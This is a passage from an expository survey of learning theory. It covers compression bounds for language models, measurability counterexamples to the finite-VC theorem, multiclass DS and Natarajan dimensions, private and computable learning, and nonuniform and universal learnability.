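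The result also does not conflict with the equivalence between learnability and uniform convergence, because that equivalence concerns one sample size that works for all distributions. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that uniform convergence can be necessary for learnability and still fail to explain why one algorithm does well on one distribution. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), treats learnability as a strict condition that can fail even when an algorithm generalises well on simple distributions.

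### Guarantees from compressed networks

Bounds based on code length depend on the particular network that training produced, not on the richest one its architecture allows. According to *Bound to Disagree* (2026), Zhou and colleagues measured the complexity of neural networks by code length in 2019, and Lotfi and colleagues tightened the bounds in 2022 and extended them to losses other than plain error in 2024. Wilson, who relies on such bounds to defend the older theory, notes that the recent ones become tighter as models grow, whereas a bound in terms of W would become looser.

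*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* gives an example for a language model with 20 training tokens per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. It is typically about 2 on the training data, or a probability of about 14%. If three bits per weight can store a version of the model that performs nearly as well, the bound adds about 1.8, for a total of 3.8, or a probability of about 2%. This guarantee is loose, but it is still far better than the loss of 10.8 from uniform guessing.

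The bound also covers only new draws of the next token after the contexts in the training data, not new documents. A bound for whole documents is much harder to obtain because language models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents. The model would have to be compressed by a factor of more than 100, which severely damages it.

Even when each weight is stored in fewer bits, the code's length still grows with W. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by encoding how to train the model again. A "student" network proposes training samples from its own current predictions, using random numbers that anyone can reproduce. A stronger "teacher" network selects which proposal the student trains on, and the code records only the selection. If the two networks make similar predictions, almost any proposal will do, and recording the selection takes very few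 bits. Anyone with the code can repeat the student's training without the teacher.

The length of this code does not depend on the number of weights. For language models trained with the usual balance of data and size, Qiu and colleagues find that it is close to one bit per weight. In the earlier example, going from three bits per weight to one would cut the largest term in the bound to a third. Qiu and colleagues obtain the tightest guarantees so far for models with billions of weights, and among models with equal loss, larger ones have shorter codes.

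These guarantees apply to the compressed network or the student, not strictly to the original network. Nagarajan and Kolter's objection still holds for the original. In their linear example, setting all the noise weights to zero gives a classifier with a good bound, but no uniform convergence bound extends to the original classifier. They suggest that compression may work in practice by removing the same kind of irregularities.

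Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a different objection, to the idea that large networks generalise because training prefers simple functions. VC theory connects generalisation to the richness of a class, and a small class can consist entirely of complicated functions. They argue that no comparable theorem connects generalisation to the simplicity of an individual function, which depends on the language used to describe it. A code-length bound does not fill this gap, because it holds for any code fixed in advance, even one that gives short strings to complicated functions.

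The bounds don't explain why training on natural data should produce networks with short descriptions in the codes people use, which is a question for experiment. Wilson points to evidence that large Transformers and real-world data share a bias towards low *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object.

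## Which conditions does the finite-VC guarantee depend on?

The theorem that every consistent learner succeeds on a class of finite VC dimension assumes that the events in its proof have well-defined probabilities. It also assumes that there are two labels, and that the training examples are drawn independently from the distribution on which the learner is later tested. It doesn't require the learner to be fast, to be computable or to protect the privacy of its training data. If one of the assumptions fails, or the learner must meet one of these requirements, finite VC dimension may no longer be enough.

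### An event without a probability

The double-sample proof bounds the probability that some concept in C fits the sample S and makes many mistakes on the second sample T. For a single concept, this event has a probability as long as the concept is a set with a well-defined probability. For the whole class, the event is the union of the events for all the concepts. A union of countably many events always has a probability, but a union of uncountably many may not, and most classes of interest, including thresholds, are uncountable.

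Blumer and colleagues (1989) adapted a construction from Durst and Dudley (1980) to give an example in which the theorem fails because of this gap. Ben-David (2015), in *Notes on Classes with Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension 1*, presents a mirror image of the example that is slightly easier to follow.

The example assumes the *Continuum Hypothesis*, which states that every infinite set of real numbers either is countable or has as many members as the whole line. Standard set theory (ZFC) can neither prove nor refute it. Under the hypothesis, one can arrange the numbers between 0 and 1 in an order, unrelated to their size, in which every non-empty set has a first member and every number has only countably many predecessors. An *initial segment* is the set of all numbers that come before a given number in this order. The class C consists of all initial segments and the whole interval.

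Of any two concepts in C, one contains the other. So for any two points, C cannot have one concept that contains only the first and another that contains only the second, which means C shatters no pair of points and has VC dimension 1. Each concept is also measurable, because it is either countable or the whole interval.

The learner that outputs the smallest initial segment containing all the positive examples is consistent. If the target is an initial segment, the output lies inside it and so contains no negative example. If the target is the whole interval, there are no negative examples.

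Now let the target be the whole interval and D the uniform distribution. All examples are positive, and the learner outputs a countable set that contains them. A countable set has probability zero under D, so the learner labels almost every new point 0 when the right label is 1, and its error is 1 however large the sample.

Ben-David shows where the proof breaks down by taking one example x in S and one example y in T. Some concept contains x and misses y exactly when x comes before y in the new order. For any fixed y, only countably many values of x come before it, so averaging over x first gives a probability of 0. For any fixed x, all but countably many values of y come after it, so averaging over y first gives 1. The shuffle in the double-sample proof gives 1/2, because exactly one of the two ways to assign a pair of different points to S and T puts the earlier point in S. If the event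 had a probability, all three calculations would agree. The shuffle argument is correct for each fixed pair of points, but the proof then averages over all pairs, and here that average does not exist.

Pestov (2011) points out in *PAC learnability versus VC dimension* that the class is still learnable. A better learner outputs the whole interval if all examples are positive, and otherwise the smallest initial segment that fits them. If the target is the whole interval, this learner is right immediately. If the target is an initial segment, the learner can output only the whole interval or one of the countably many segments inside the target, and a countable class causes no measurability problems. The example therefore shows only that not every consistent learner succeeds.

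### The same failure in ordinary set theory

Pestov asked whether such an example exists without any extra axiom. Campos, Fernandes and Rodrigues constructed one using only ZFC in *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One* (August 2026).

Campos and colleagues replace countable sets with *null* sets, which have probability zero under the uniform distribution. A union of countably many null sets is null, but a union of enough of them is not, since the interval is the union of its single points. They take the smallest number of null sets whose union is not null and arrange them in a well-ordered list. They then build a chain of null sets, each containing the corresponding set from the list and all earlier members of the chain. Each member combines fewer sets than the full list contains, so it can be null, but the union Y of the whole chain is not null.

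The class consists of the chain, the empty set and the whole interval, so its VC dimension is again 1. D is the uniform distribution restricted to a smallest measurable set containing Y and rescaled, so every measurable set containing Y has probability 1. The learner outputs the empty set if there are no positive examples, the whole interval if some positive example lies outside Y, and otherwise the first member of the chain that contains all positive examples. This learner is consistent. If the target is the whole interval, its error is 1 whenever the entire sample lies in Y. The set of such samples may not be measurable, but every measurable event that contains it has probability 1, so no bound below 1 on the chance of failure can hold.

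Campos and colleagues note that their theorem concerns only this one learner, and that another may succeed on the same class. Assuming *Martin's Axiom*, Pestov proved that a class is PAC learnable, meaning that at least one learner succeeds on it, exactly when its VC dimension is finite, provided only that each concept has a well-defined probability under every distribution. Martin's Axiom follows from the Continuum Hypothesis but is also compatible with its failure. It implies that a union of null sets is null whenever there are fewer of them than there are real numbers.

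Pestov's learner lists the concepts so that each has fewer predecessors than the class has members, and outputs the first concept that fits the sample. The output is always the target or one of its predecessors, and Martin's Axiom implies that so few concepts cannot cause the problem. The bad learner of 1989 also outputs the first concept that fits, but its list puts the whole interval last, after as many segments as there are real numbers. Pestov's learner exists only as a mathematical object, because nobody can write out Pestov's list.

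Martin's Axiom is consistent with ZFC, so nobody can prove in ZFC alone that some class of this kind has finite VC dimension but no successful learner. Pestov left open whether ZFC alone is enough to prove that every class of this kind with finite VC dimension has a successful learner.

### Conditions that practical classes meet

Blumer and colleagues call a class *well behaved* if the two events in their proof always have probabilities. They also give a condition that is easier to check. A class C is *universally separable* if it has a countable subclass C₀ such that every concept in C is the limit of a sequence from C₀, meaning that at each point the labels in the sequence eventually equal the concept's label. For thresholds, C₀ can be the thresholds with rational cut-offs. If a sequence of rational cut-offs rises towards a, the corresponding thresholds eventually give each number the same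 label as the threshold at a.

This condition works because the double-sample event involves only finitely many points. If some concept in C misleads on those points, a concept in C₀ labels them the same way and misleads too, so the event is a union of countably many events, one for each concept in C₀. Rectangles and half-spaces are also universally separable. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the class of all single points between 0 and 1 is well behaved without meeting it.

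Krapp and Wirth's *Measurability in the Fundamental Theorem of Statistical Learning* (2024) examines the agnostic version of the theorem, whose published proofs often rely on such assumptions without stating them. The paper sets out what a rigorous proof needs and gives sufficient conditions for classes definable in o-minimal structures. These classes include neural networks with ReLU units or the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped activation function.

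*Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning* (April 2026) weakens the requirement for the realizable case. Krapp and Wirth require certain quantities to be *Borel* measurable, which means that the events involved can be built from simple sets by countably many unions, intersections and complements. The 2026 paper shows that it is enough for the double-sample event to differ from a Borel event only by a set of probability zero under each distribution. Every class with real parameters meets this condition if its labels are a Borel function of the parameters and the input together. The double-sample event is then the projection of a Borel set, obtained by ignoring the parameters. Such a projection is not always Borel, but it always has a probability. The proof assistant Lean has checked the argument.

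The new condition is strictly weaker. Let A be a set of real numbers that is a projection of a Borel set but is not itself Borel, and let C consist of the empty set and the one-point subsets of A. If the target is the empty set, some concept misleads on the pair (x, y) exactly when y is in A and y ≠ x. This event is not Borel because A is not Borel, but it has a probability under every distribution.

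Blumer and colleagues remark that virtually any class used in a machine-learning application is well behaved, and the finite classes that a computer can store are always well behaved.

### Examples that depend on each other

The guarantee assumes that the examples are drawn independently. The double-sample proof uses this assumption when it treats all orders of the 2m points as equally likely. Successive measurements from one patient or one sensor usually violate it because they tend to resemble each other.

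Part of the theorem still holds for *stationary ergodic* processes, in which the probabilities do not change over time and the long-run frequency of every event equals its probability. *Uniform convergence of Vapnik--Chervonenkis classes under ergodic sampling* (2010) proves that sample frequencies converge to the true probabilities for all concepts in a class of finite VC dimension at once. But the convergence can be arbitrarily slow, so no sample size works for all such processes.

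The guarantee depends on the examples being independent. Suppose instead that each example repeats the previous one with probability 0.999 and is otherwise a fresh draw from D. A sample of 1,000 examples contains only about two fresh draws on average. The rectangle learner, which needed 176 independent examples, would need about 175,000 examples from this process. As the probability of repetition approaches 1, the required sample size grows without limit, although the VC dimension of the class is still 4.

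### A test distribution that differs from the training distribution

The PAC guarantee bounds the error under the distribution D that produced the sample. It applies to a different test distribution D′ only to the extent that D′ resembles D. If the hypothesis has error at most ε under D, and no event is more than B times as likely under D′ as under D, then the region where the hypothesis is wrong has probability at most Bε under D′.

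This factor can be large. If one group makes up 1% of the training population and 50% of the test population, B is at least 50. A hypothesis that is wrong about every member of that group and right about everyone else has an error of 1% in training and 50% in use. To guarantee an error of 10% in use when B is 50, the learner must reach an error of 0.2% under D, which takes about 50 times as many examples, ignoring logarithmic factors.

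If the test distribution D′ gives weight to regions where the training distribution D gives none, a learner can fail however many examples it sees. Let D be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the target be a threshold that labels points 1 up to a cut-off at 2, so all training labels are 1. Given many examples, a learner that places its cut-off just after the largest positive example puts it near 1. If D′ is uniform between 1 and 3, the learner is wrong on about half of new points, even though thresholds have VC dimension 1 and its error under D is essentially zero.

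### More than two labels

Much of the theory still holds for any finite number of labels. With infinitely many, a class can be learnable even though uniform convergence fails and some ERM learners fail badly.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook gives an example whose domain is the positive integers. For every set A of integers that is finite or omits only finitely many integers, the concept h_A labels each member of A with the set A itself and every other integer with "none". A single example labeled A therefore identifies the target. A learner that answers "none" everywhere until it sees another label needs only (1/ε) ln(1/δ) examples, the same bound as for the class of sets that omit one point.

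When a bad ERM learner has seen only "none", it instead outputs h_A, where A is the set of all integers outside its sample. This concept also fits the sample perfectly. But if the correct label is always "none" and D is uniform on the first million integers, the learner's error after 1,000 examples is at least 99.9%.

The *Graph dimension* is finite exactly when uniform convergence holds. It is the largest number of points for which some fixed labelling exists such that concepts in C can agree with it on any subset of the points and disagree on all the rest. In the example it is infinite, because for any finite set of points, concepts in C can differ from "none" on any part of the set. Learnability needs another measure, and there have been two main candidates:

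- The *Natarajan dimension* is the size of the largest set of points for which one can choose two different labels per point so that C produces every combination of the chosen labels.
- The *Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz (DS) dimension* is the size of the largest set of points on which C produces some finite, non-empty collection of labellings with the following property. For every labelling in the collection and every point, the collection contains another labelling that differs at that point and nowhere else.

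With two labels, the Natarajan and DS dimensions both equal the VC dimension, but with three they can differ. Suppose C produces the labellings 11, 12, 22, 23, 33 and 31 on two points. Changing only the first label of any of these can give another in the list, and so can changing only the second. For example, 11 can become 31 or 12. The DS dimension is therefore 2. The Natarajan dimension is only 1, because no choice of two labels for the first point and two for the second has all four of its combinations in the list.

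In 2022 Brukhim, Carmon, Dinur, Moran and Yehudayoff proved that a class is PAC learnable exactly when its DS dimension is finite, whatever the number of labels. They also constructed classes of Natarajan dimension 1 that are not learnable. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz had shown in 2014 that some learnable classes have no successful proper learner. With two labels, ERM is a proper learner that succeeds on every learnable class satisfying the measurability condition.

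The Natarajan dimension still matters in the agnostic case. Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification*, proved in November 2025 that, apart from logarithmic factors and the dependence on δ,

DS^1.5/ε + Nat/ε²

examples are enough, where DS and Nat are the two dimensions. Their learner first uses some of the data to find a short list of candidate labels for each object, which accounts for the first term. It then chooses among the candidates, as if there were only finitely many labels, and this accounts for the second. Pabbaraju (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning*, reduced the first term to DS/ε, which matches the known lower bound. If DS is 1,000 and Nat is 10, the two terms are equal at ε = 0.01. For larger ε the DS dimension largely determines the sample size, and for smaller ε the Natarajan dimension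 does.

Pabbaraju's improvement comes from the realizable case, where 9.64 (DS + log(2/δ))/ε examples are enough. The learner is a majority vote of one-inclusion graph predictors, and the proof confirms a 2014 conjecture of Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz about the density of these graphs. Since the DS dimension equals the VC dimension for two labels, the bound also covers yes/no classes. Its constant is far below the 1,800 and 10⁷ in the bounds for votes among consistent hypotheses.

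*Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the error rates between the realizable and agnostic cases for finite label sets of any size. If the best concept in C has error L, the smallest possible excess over L after n examples is of order √(L × Nat/n) + DS/n, up to logarithmic factors. When L is zero, only the DS term remains.

For classes with many labels, the size of a sample compression scheme may also have to grow with the sample. Pabbaraju shows that on the order of DS × log m examples are always enough to compress a sample of size m, and that some classes need that many.

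### Finding a consistent concept can be hard

The theorem assumes that the learner finds a concept that fits the sample, but sets no limit on how long this takes. For example, there are about 27^n rules on n bits that are an OR of at most three conjunctions, so the VC dimension of this class is below 5n and a modest sample is enough. But finding a rule of this form that fits the sample is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast solution. Leonard Pitt and Valiant published this result in 1988.

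Their proof uses the problem of colouring the nodes of a network with three colours so that linked nodes have different colours. Each node has its own bit and a positive example in which only that bit is off. Each link has a negative example in which only the bits of its two nodes are off.

If a colouring exists, it gives a consistent rule. The conjunction for each colour requires the bits of all nodes not of that colour to be on. The positive example for a node satisfies the conjunction for that node's colour. The negative example for a link switches off the bits of two nodes of different colours. At least one of them is not red, so the example violates the red conjunction, and it violates the other two for the same reason.

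Conversely, a consistent rule gives a colouring, in which each node's colour is a conjunction in the rule that the node's positive example satisfies. Suppose two linked nodes had the same colour. Each of their two bits is on in one of their positive examples and off in the other, so the conjunction cannot depend on either bit. All other bits are on in both positive examples and in the negative example for the link, so the negative example would also satisfy the conjunction, and the rule would wrongly label it positive.

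An improper learner avoids the difficulty, because the elimination algorithm from the first section learns this class quickly by using ANDs of clauses. Blumer and colleagues take a similar approach to unions of rectangles. Finding the fewest rectangles that cover all the positive examples and no negative ones is NP-hard. A greedy algorithm instead repeatedly picks the rectangle that covers the most uncovered positive examples. It uses at most s ln p + 1 rectangles, where s is the smallest possible number and p is the number of positive examples. With s = 10 and p = 1,000, that is at most 70 rectangles, and the VC dimension of such unions grows slowly enough for the sample bound to remain useful.

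For some classes, such as the circuits in Valiant's encryption argument, letting the learner use hypotheses from outside the class does not make fast learning possible either. Blumer and colleagues cite a result of Kearns and Valiant that, under specific cryptographic assumptions, no fast learner of any kind exists for Boolean formulas of polynomial size.

### Learners that a computer can run

Even when a class has finite VC dimension, its learner may have to be uncomputable. Kattermann and Krapp (2026), in *Recursively Enumerably Representable Classes and Computable Versions of the Fundamental Theorem*, study learners that must be computable functions, for which finite VC dimension does not characterise learnability. Earlier work restored a version of the theorem with an *effective VC dimension*, the smallest k for which some program, given any k + 1 points, finds a labelling that C does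 not produce. An ordinary VC dimension of k means only that such a labelling always exists.

The impossibility proof shows why a computable learner requires a program that finds labellings C does not produce. Suppose a computable learner gives an answer for every sample and needs m examples for ε = δ = 1/8. Given any 2m points, a program can try every labelling, run the learner on every possible sequence of m draws, and count how often its error exceeds 1/8. By the impossibility theorem, this happens with probability at least 1/7 for some labelling. If C produced that labelling, the probability would be at most 1/8, so the program has found a labelling that C does not produce. If no program can find such labellings for a class, the class has no computable learner of this kind, even if its VC dimension is finite.

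### Learning without revealing the examples

If the examples are medical records, the learner's output should not disclose any of them. A randomised learner is *differentially private* if replacing any one example changes the probability of every set of outputs by at most a small factor, plus a tiny constant. The threshold learner that puts its cut-off just after the largest positive example is not private, because its output reveals that example.

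For a finite class, a private learner can choose each concept with a probability that falls exponentially with its number of mistakes. On the order of ln|C| examples are then enough, so the sample size again depends on the number of concepts. For thresholds, some such dependence is unavoidable. Alon, Livni, Malliaris and Moran proved in 2019 that any private learner for thresholds on N points needs at least on the order of log* N examples, where log* N is the number of times one must take the base-2 logarithm before N falls to 1 or below. This grows extremely slowly, and is only 5 for N = 2⁶⁴, but it has no upper limit. Thresholds on an infinite line therefore have no private learner, even though their VC dimension is 1.

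Private learning depends on the *Littlestone dimension* of C, which is defined using binary trees with a domain point at every branching. The left branch stands for the label 0 and the right branch for 1. C *realises* such a tree if, for every path from top to bottom, some concept in C gives the points on the path the labels along it. The Littlestone dimension is the largest n for which C realises a complete tree of depth n, or infinity if there is no largest n. It equals the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best deterministic learner when the points arrive one at a time and the learner must predict each label before seeing it.

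The Littlestone dimension is at least the VC dimension, because a shattered set of d points gives a tree of depth d with the i-th point at every node on level i. It can be much larger, since the later points in a tree may depend on the earlier labels. For thresholds between 0 and 1, the tree can start with the point 0.5. If its label is 1, the cut-off lies above it and the next point is 0.75. If its label is 0, the next point is 0.25. This halving can continue forever, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite. A class of a million thresholds has Littlestone dimension 19, because a million cut-offs allow 19 complete rounds of halving.

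Alon and colleagues proved that every privately learnable class has finite Littlestone dimension, and Bun, Livni and Moran proved the converse in 2020. The private version of the theorem therefore has the same form as the original, with Littlestone dimension in place of VC dimension.

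## In what weaker senses can a class of infinite VC dimension be learned?

In the impossibility proof, the opponent picks the distribution D and the target c after the designer has fixed the learner and the sample size. Under each weaker definition of learning, the opponent must commit earlier or choose from fewer distributions, and some classes of infinite VC dimension become learnable.

| Kind of learning | Order of choices | Classes that can be learned |
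|---|---|---|
| PAC | learner and sample size, then D and c | finite VC dimension |
| Known distribution | D, then learner and sample size, then c | finitely many concepts approximate the whole class under D |
| Restricted family | learner and sample size, then c and a D from a given family | no general description known |
| Nonuniform | learner, then c, then sample size, then D | countable unions of classes of finite VC dimension |
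| Universal | learner, then D and c, then sample size | practically every class |

### A known distribution

Suppose the designer knows D before choosing the learner, and only the target is unknown. In the definition, "for every D" then moves to the front. The distance between two concepts is the probability that they label an object drawn from D differently. An *ε-cover* is a finite set of concepts in C such that every concept in C is within distance ε of one of them. Let N(ε) be the size of the smallest ε-cover.

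Benedek and Itai proved in 1988 that C is learnable under D exactly when N(ε) is finite for every ε. Kulkarni (1989), in *On Metric Entropy, Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension, and Learnability for a Class of Distributions*, points out that log₂ N(ε) is the *metric entropy* that mathematicians had already studied in other contexts. Kulkarni also restates the bounds of Benedek and Itai:

- (32/ε) ln(N(ε/2)/δ) examples are enough.
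- Every learner needs at least log₂((1 − δ) N(2ε)) examples.

For the first bound, the learner chooses an ε/2-cover before seeing any data and outputs the member with the fewest mistakes on the sample. Some member has error at most ε/2, and a member with error above ε will very probably make more mistakes than that one. A union bound over the cover completes the proof. The bound therefore depends on the number of hypotheses again, but only on the number that differ noticeably under D.

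The second bound uses a largest possible set of concepts that are all more than 2ε apart. These concepts form a 2ε-cover, since otherwise we could add another, so there are at least N(2ε) of them. Any m points can be labeled in at most 2^m ways, so the learner has at most 2^m possible outputs on those points. Each output is within ε of at most one chosen concept. If the target is drawn uniformly at random from the chosen concepts, the learner succeeds with probability at most 2^m/N(2ε), so 2^m/N(2ε) must be at least 1 − δ.

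The class of all finite subsets of the interval from 0 to 1 has infinite VC dimension, because it shatters every finite set. But if every point has probability zero under D, so does every finite set. The empty set is then at distance zero from every concept, so N(ε) = 1 and the learner can output the empty set without seeing any examples.

Kulkarni adds the whole interval to this class. Now N(ε) = 2 for ε below 1, and one example is enough. If its label is 1, the learner outputs the whole interval, and otherwise it outputs the empty set. A consistent learner can still have error 1, because when the target is the whole interval, the finite set of sampled points fits the data. So uniform convergence is not necessary for learning under a single distribution, although it is equivalent to PAC learnability over all distributions.

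Knowing D does not make every class learnable. Let D be uniform on [0, 1], and let C contain every set that can be built from intervals by countably many unions, intersections and complements. For each n, C contains the set of numbers whose n-th binary digit is 1. Any two of these sets are at distance 1/2, so C has no finite cover for ε below 1/4 and is not learnable under D.

The cover size N(ε) is bounded over all distributions at once if and only if the VC dimension is finite. Dudley showed in 1978 that a class of VC dimension d has N(ε) at most of order (ln(1/ε)/ε)^(d+1) under every D. Kulkarni shows that, for ε up to 1/4, N(ε) ≥ e^(2(1/2 − 2ε)²d) under some D. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, this lower bound is about 66 million concepts.

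### A restricted family of distributions

Often the designer knows something about D but not D itself. The order of choices is then the same as in PAC learning, but the guarantee must hold only for distributions in a given family.

One natural family consists of all distributions that give every single point probability zero. The learner that outputs either the empty set or the whole interval works for all of them. Pestov (2011), in *PAC learnability under non-atomic measures*, finds the general condition for this family by replacing the points in the definition of shattering with uncountable sets. C shatters the uncountable sets A₁, …, Aₙ if, for every subcollection of them, some concept in C contains all the sets in the subcollection and no point of the others. The *VC dimension modulo countable sets* is the largest n for which C shatters some n uncountable sets, or infinity if there is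 no largest.

The class of all finite sets of real numbers and their complements has infinite ordinary VC dimension, but its VC dimension modulo countable sets is 1. No concept in the class contains all of one uncountable set A₁ and none of another, A₂, because such a concept would be infinite and have an infinite complement. The class of finite unions of intervals still has infinite VC dimension modulo countable sets, because it shatters any number of disjoint intervals.

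Under Martin's Axiom, and for domains such as the real line, Pestov proves that a class is learnable over this family exactly when its VC dimension modulo countable sets is finite. The proof that this dimension must be finite repeats the impossibility argument with uncountable sets in place of points. If C shatters 2m such sets, the opponent gives each a probability of 1/(2m), spread so that no single point has positive probability. For universally separable classes, the result needs no extra axiom, and every consistent learner succeeds when the dimension is finite.

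For a general family of distributions, Benedek and Itai conjectured that C is learnable exactly when, for each ε, a single finite number bounds N(ε) for every distribution in the family. The lower bound for a known distribution implies that this condition is necessary. Kulkarni confirmed the conjecture for several kinds of family, including all finite families.

In another of Kulkarni's cases, a little uncertainty about D is enough to bring back the original condition. Suppose 99% of the examples come from a known distribution and 1% from an arbitrary one. C is then learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. An overall error of 0.1% allows an error of at most 10% on the arbitrary part, so a learner that reaches every accuracy in this setting would also learn C under every distribution.

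Dudley, Kulkarni and colleagues (1994), in *A Metric Entropy Bound is Not Sufficient for Learnability*, disproved the conjecture with a counterexample. Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *Do PAC-Learners Learn the Marginal Distribution?*, give a similar one in which the objects are infinite sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. The concept fᵢ labels a sequence 1 if its i-th digit is 0. Under the distribution Dᵢ, the i-th digit is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. Every other digit j is usually 2, and is 0 or 1 with probability eⱼ = 1/log₂(j + 255) each.

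The covers have bounded size. Under any Dᵢ, all but finitely many concepts label almost everything 0, so one of these concepts can approximate nearly all the others. For ε = 0.1, about a million concepts are enough for every i.

Yet no sample size works if the opponent chooses Dᵢ together with the target fᵢ. The i-th digit is then 0 in every positive example and 1 in every negative one, but other digits can match the labels by chance. Digit j matches all m labels with probability eⱼ^m. Among the first million digits, about 165 match three examples by chance. For larger m the matches are rarer, but the sum of eⱼ^m over all j is still infinite, so with enough digits there are as many false matches as the opponent wants. Hopkins and colleagues choose i at random with probabilities proportional to eᵢ^m, which makes every matching digit equally likely to be the true one. If the learner picks a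 wrong digit, its error is 1/2, whereas a learner that knew Dᵢ would know i.

### Why no ordinary dimension describes restricted families

After the conjecture failed, the question was whether some other dimension could replace VC dimension for restricted families. Lechner and Ben-David (2024) proved in *Inherent limitations of dimensions for characterizing learnability of distribution classes* that no dimension of the usual kind can. They give two precise definitions of "the usual kind", and VC dimension satisfies both.

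Under the first definition, a dimension assigns each learning problem a whole number or infinity. This value must be finite exactly when the problem is learnable, and together with ε and δ it must give an upper bound on the sample size.

To rule this out, Lechner and Ben-David take distributions that put probability 1 − γ on the point 0 and spread the remaining γ evenly over some of the points 1 to 2n. The class contains every labelling, so learning to accuracy γ/8 takes at least n examples. They then combine infinitely many such collections of distributions, with γ shrinking towards zero and n growing arbitrarily fast. The combined collection is still learnable. For any ε, a learner that knows only the label of the point 0 is accurate enough when γ ≤ ε. The finitely many other collections involve only finitely many points, whose labels the learner can memorise.

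The sample size of a learnable problem can therefore grow faster than any given function of 1/ε. But a dimension with whole-number values gives only a countable list of bounds, one for each value. Some function eventually exceeds every bound on the list, such as one that exceeds the first k bounds at accuracy 1/k. None of the bounds holds for a learnable problem whose sample size grows faster than this function.

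In the second definition, a dimension is a countable list of properties, such as "C shatters some set of k points" for each k. A problem is unlearnable exactly when it has every property on the list, and a finite part of the problem is enough to prove that it has any one of them. For VC dimension, 2^k concepts are enough to prove that C shatters a set of k points.

Suppose such a list existed. For each k, fixing γ at 1/k and allowing every n gives an unlearnable problem, and a finite part of that problem is enough to prove the k-th property. The problem that combines these parts for all k has every property on the list, so it should be unlearnable. But for a given ε, only finitely many of the parts have γ above ε, and a learner that uses only the label of the point 0 handles the rest. So the combined problem is learnable, which is a contradiction.

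Both arguments use problems that can be learned to some accuracy but no further. The fundamental theorem rules out such problems in the ordinary PAC model.

The theorems do not rule out a *scale-sensitive* dimension, which has a separate value for each accuracy. The fat-shattering dimension is one for real-valued functions. According to *Scale-Sensitive Shattering*, if this dimension is infinite at scale γ, the class is not learnable at scale γ/2, and if it is finite, the class is learnable at every scale above γ/2. Nobody has found a counterpart for yes/no classes over a restricted family of distributions.

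### A sample size that depends on the target

In *nonuniform* learning, the number of examples m(ε, δ, c) may depend on the target c but not on the distribution D, and the same learner must work for all targets. Benedek and Itai proved that a class is learnable in this sense exactly when it is a countable union of classes of finite VC dimension.

Convex polygons and finite unions of intervals both meet this condition, because bounding the number of sides or intervals makes the VC dimension finite.

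The NTUA lecture slides *Nonuniform Learnability* (2018) give a short proof that the condition is necessary. Let Cₙ contain the targets for which the learner needs at most n examples when ε and δ are both 1/8. Every target belongs to some Cₙ. If Cₙ shattered 2n points, the learner would need more than n examples for some target in Cₙ, by the impossibility theorem. So no Cₙ shatters 2n points, and every Cₙ has finite VC dimension.

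The proof in the other direction uses *structural risk minimisation*, a technique that Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced in 1974. Let C be the union of C₁, C₂, … with VC dimensions d₁, d₂, …, and divide δ among them as the Occam bounds divided it among single concepts. For example, Cₖ can have the share δ/(k(k + 1)), since these shares add up to δ. Applying the double-sample bound to each Cₖ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every concept in every Cₖ that fits the sample satisfies

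error ≤ (2/m) (dₖ log₂(2em/dₖ) + log₂(2k(k + 1)/δ)).

The learner finds the first Cₖ that contains a concept fitting the sample, and outputs such a concept. If no concept fits, it minimises the sample error plus a penalty that increases with dₖ.

If the target is a union of s intervals, the learner never needs more than s intervals to fit the sample, so the bound for Cₛ applies, with dₛ = 2s. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 550 examples are enough for one interval, 4,320 for ten and 40,800 for a hundred. A user who doesn't know s cannot choose the sample size in advance, but the bounds hold for all k at once, so the user can bound the error from the number of intervals in the output. For example, if three intervals fit 4,320 examples, the error is at most 3.7% with 95% confidence.

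The class of all sets of positive integers is not learnable in this sense. Suppose it were a countable union of classes C₁, C₂, … of finite VC dimension. Divide the positive integers into disjoint blocks, with the n-th block too large for Cₙ to shatter. On the n-th block, pick a labelling that Cₙ does not produce. Together these labellings define a set of positive integers that belongs to none of the Cₙ.

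### Convergence for every distribution, without a rate

The memorising learner does eventually succeed on that class under any fixed distribution. This is a still weaker kind of learning, in which one learner must work for every distribution D and target concept c, but the sample size it needs may depend on both. A learner is *universally consistent* if, for every distribution, its expected error tends to the lowest possible error as the sample grows.

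The *k-nearest-neighbour rule* is one such learner. It gives a new point the majority label of the k closest points in the sample. Stone proved in 1977 that rules of this type are universally consistent if, as the sample grows, k grows without bound but k divided by the sample size shrinks to zero. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the first proof that universal consistency is possible, and reports that later work extended universal consistency to every separable metric space, which includes most domains in practice.

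Such a learner has no guaranteed rate at which its error falls. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi proved that for any learner, and any sequence of numbers tending to zero, there is a distribution under which the learner's error is at least as large as the corresponding term of the sequence at infinitely many sample sizes. For example, suppose a random positive integer is j or larger with probability 1/log₂(j + 1), and the target labels every integer 1. The memorising learner errs exactly on the integers it has not seen, so its expected error is about 17% after 1,000 examples and still about 7% after a million. The error falls even more slowly under some other distributions.

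### Three possible rates

Since some classes allow much faster learning, Bousquet and colleagues asked what the fastest guaranteed rate is for each class. A class is *universally learnable at rate R* if some learner has, for every D and c, an expected error of at most K × R(kn) after n examples, where the constants K and k may depend on D and c. Bousquet and colleagues proved that a class with at least three concepts has one of only three optimal rates:

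- exponential, where R(n) = e^(−n)
- linear, where R(n) = 1/n
- arbitrarily slow, where the error tends to zero but no rate holds for all distributions.

Their learners need a measurability condition on the class, as the classical theorem does.

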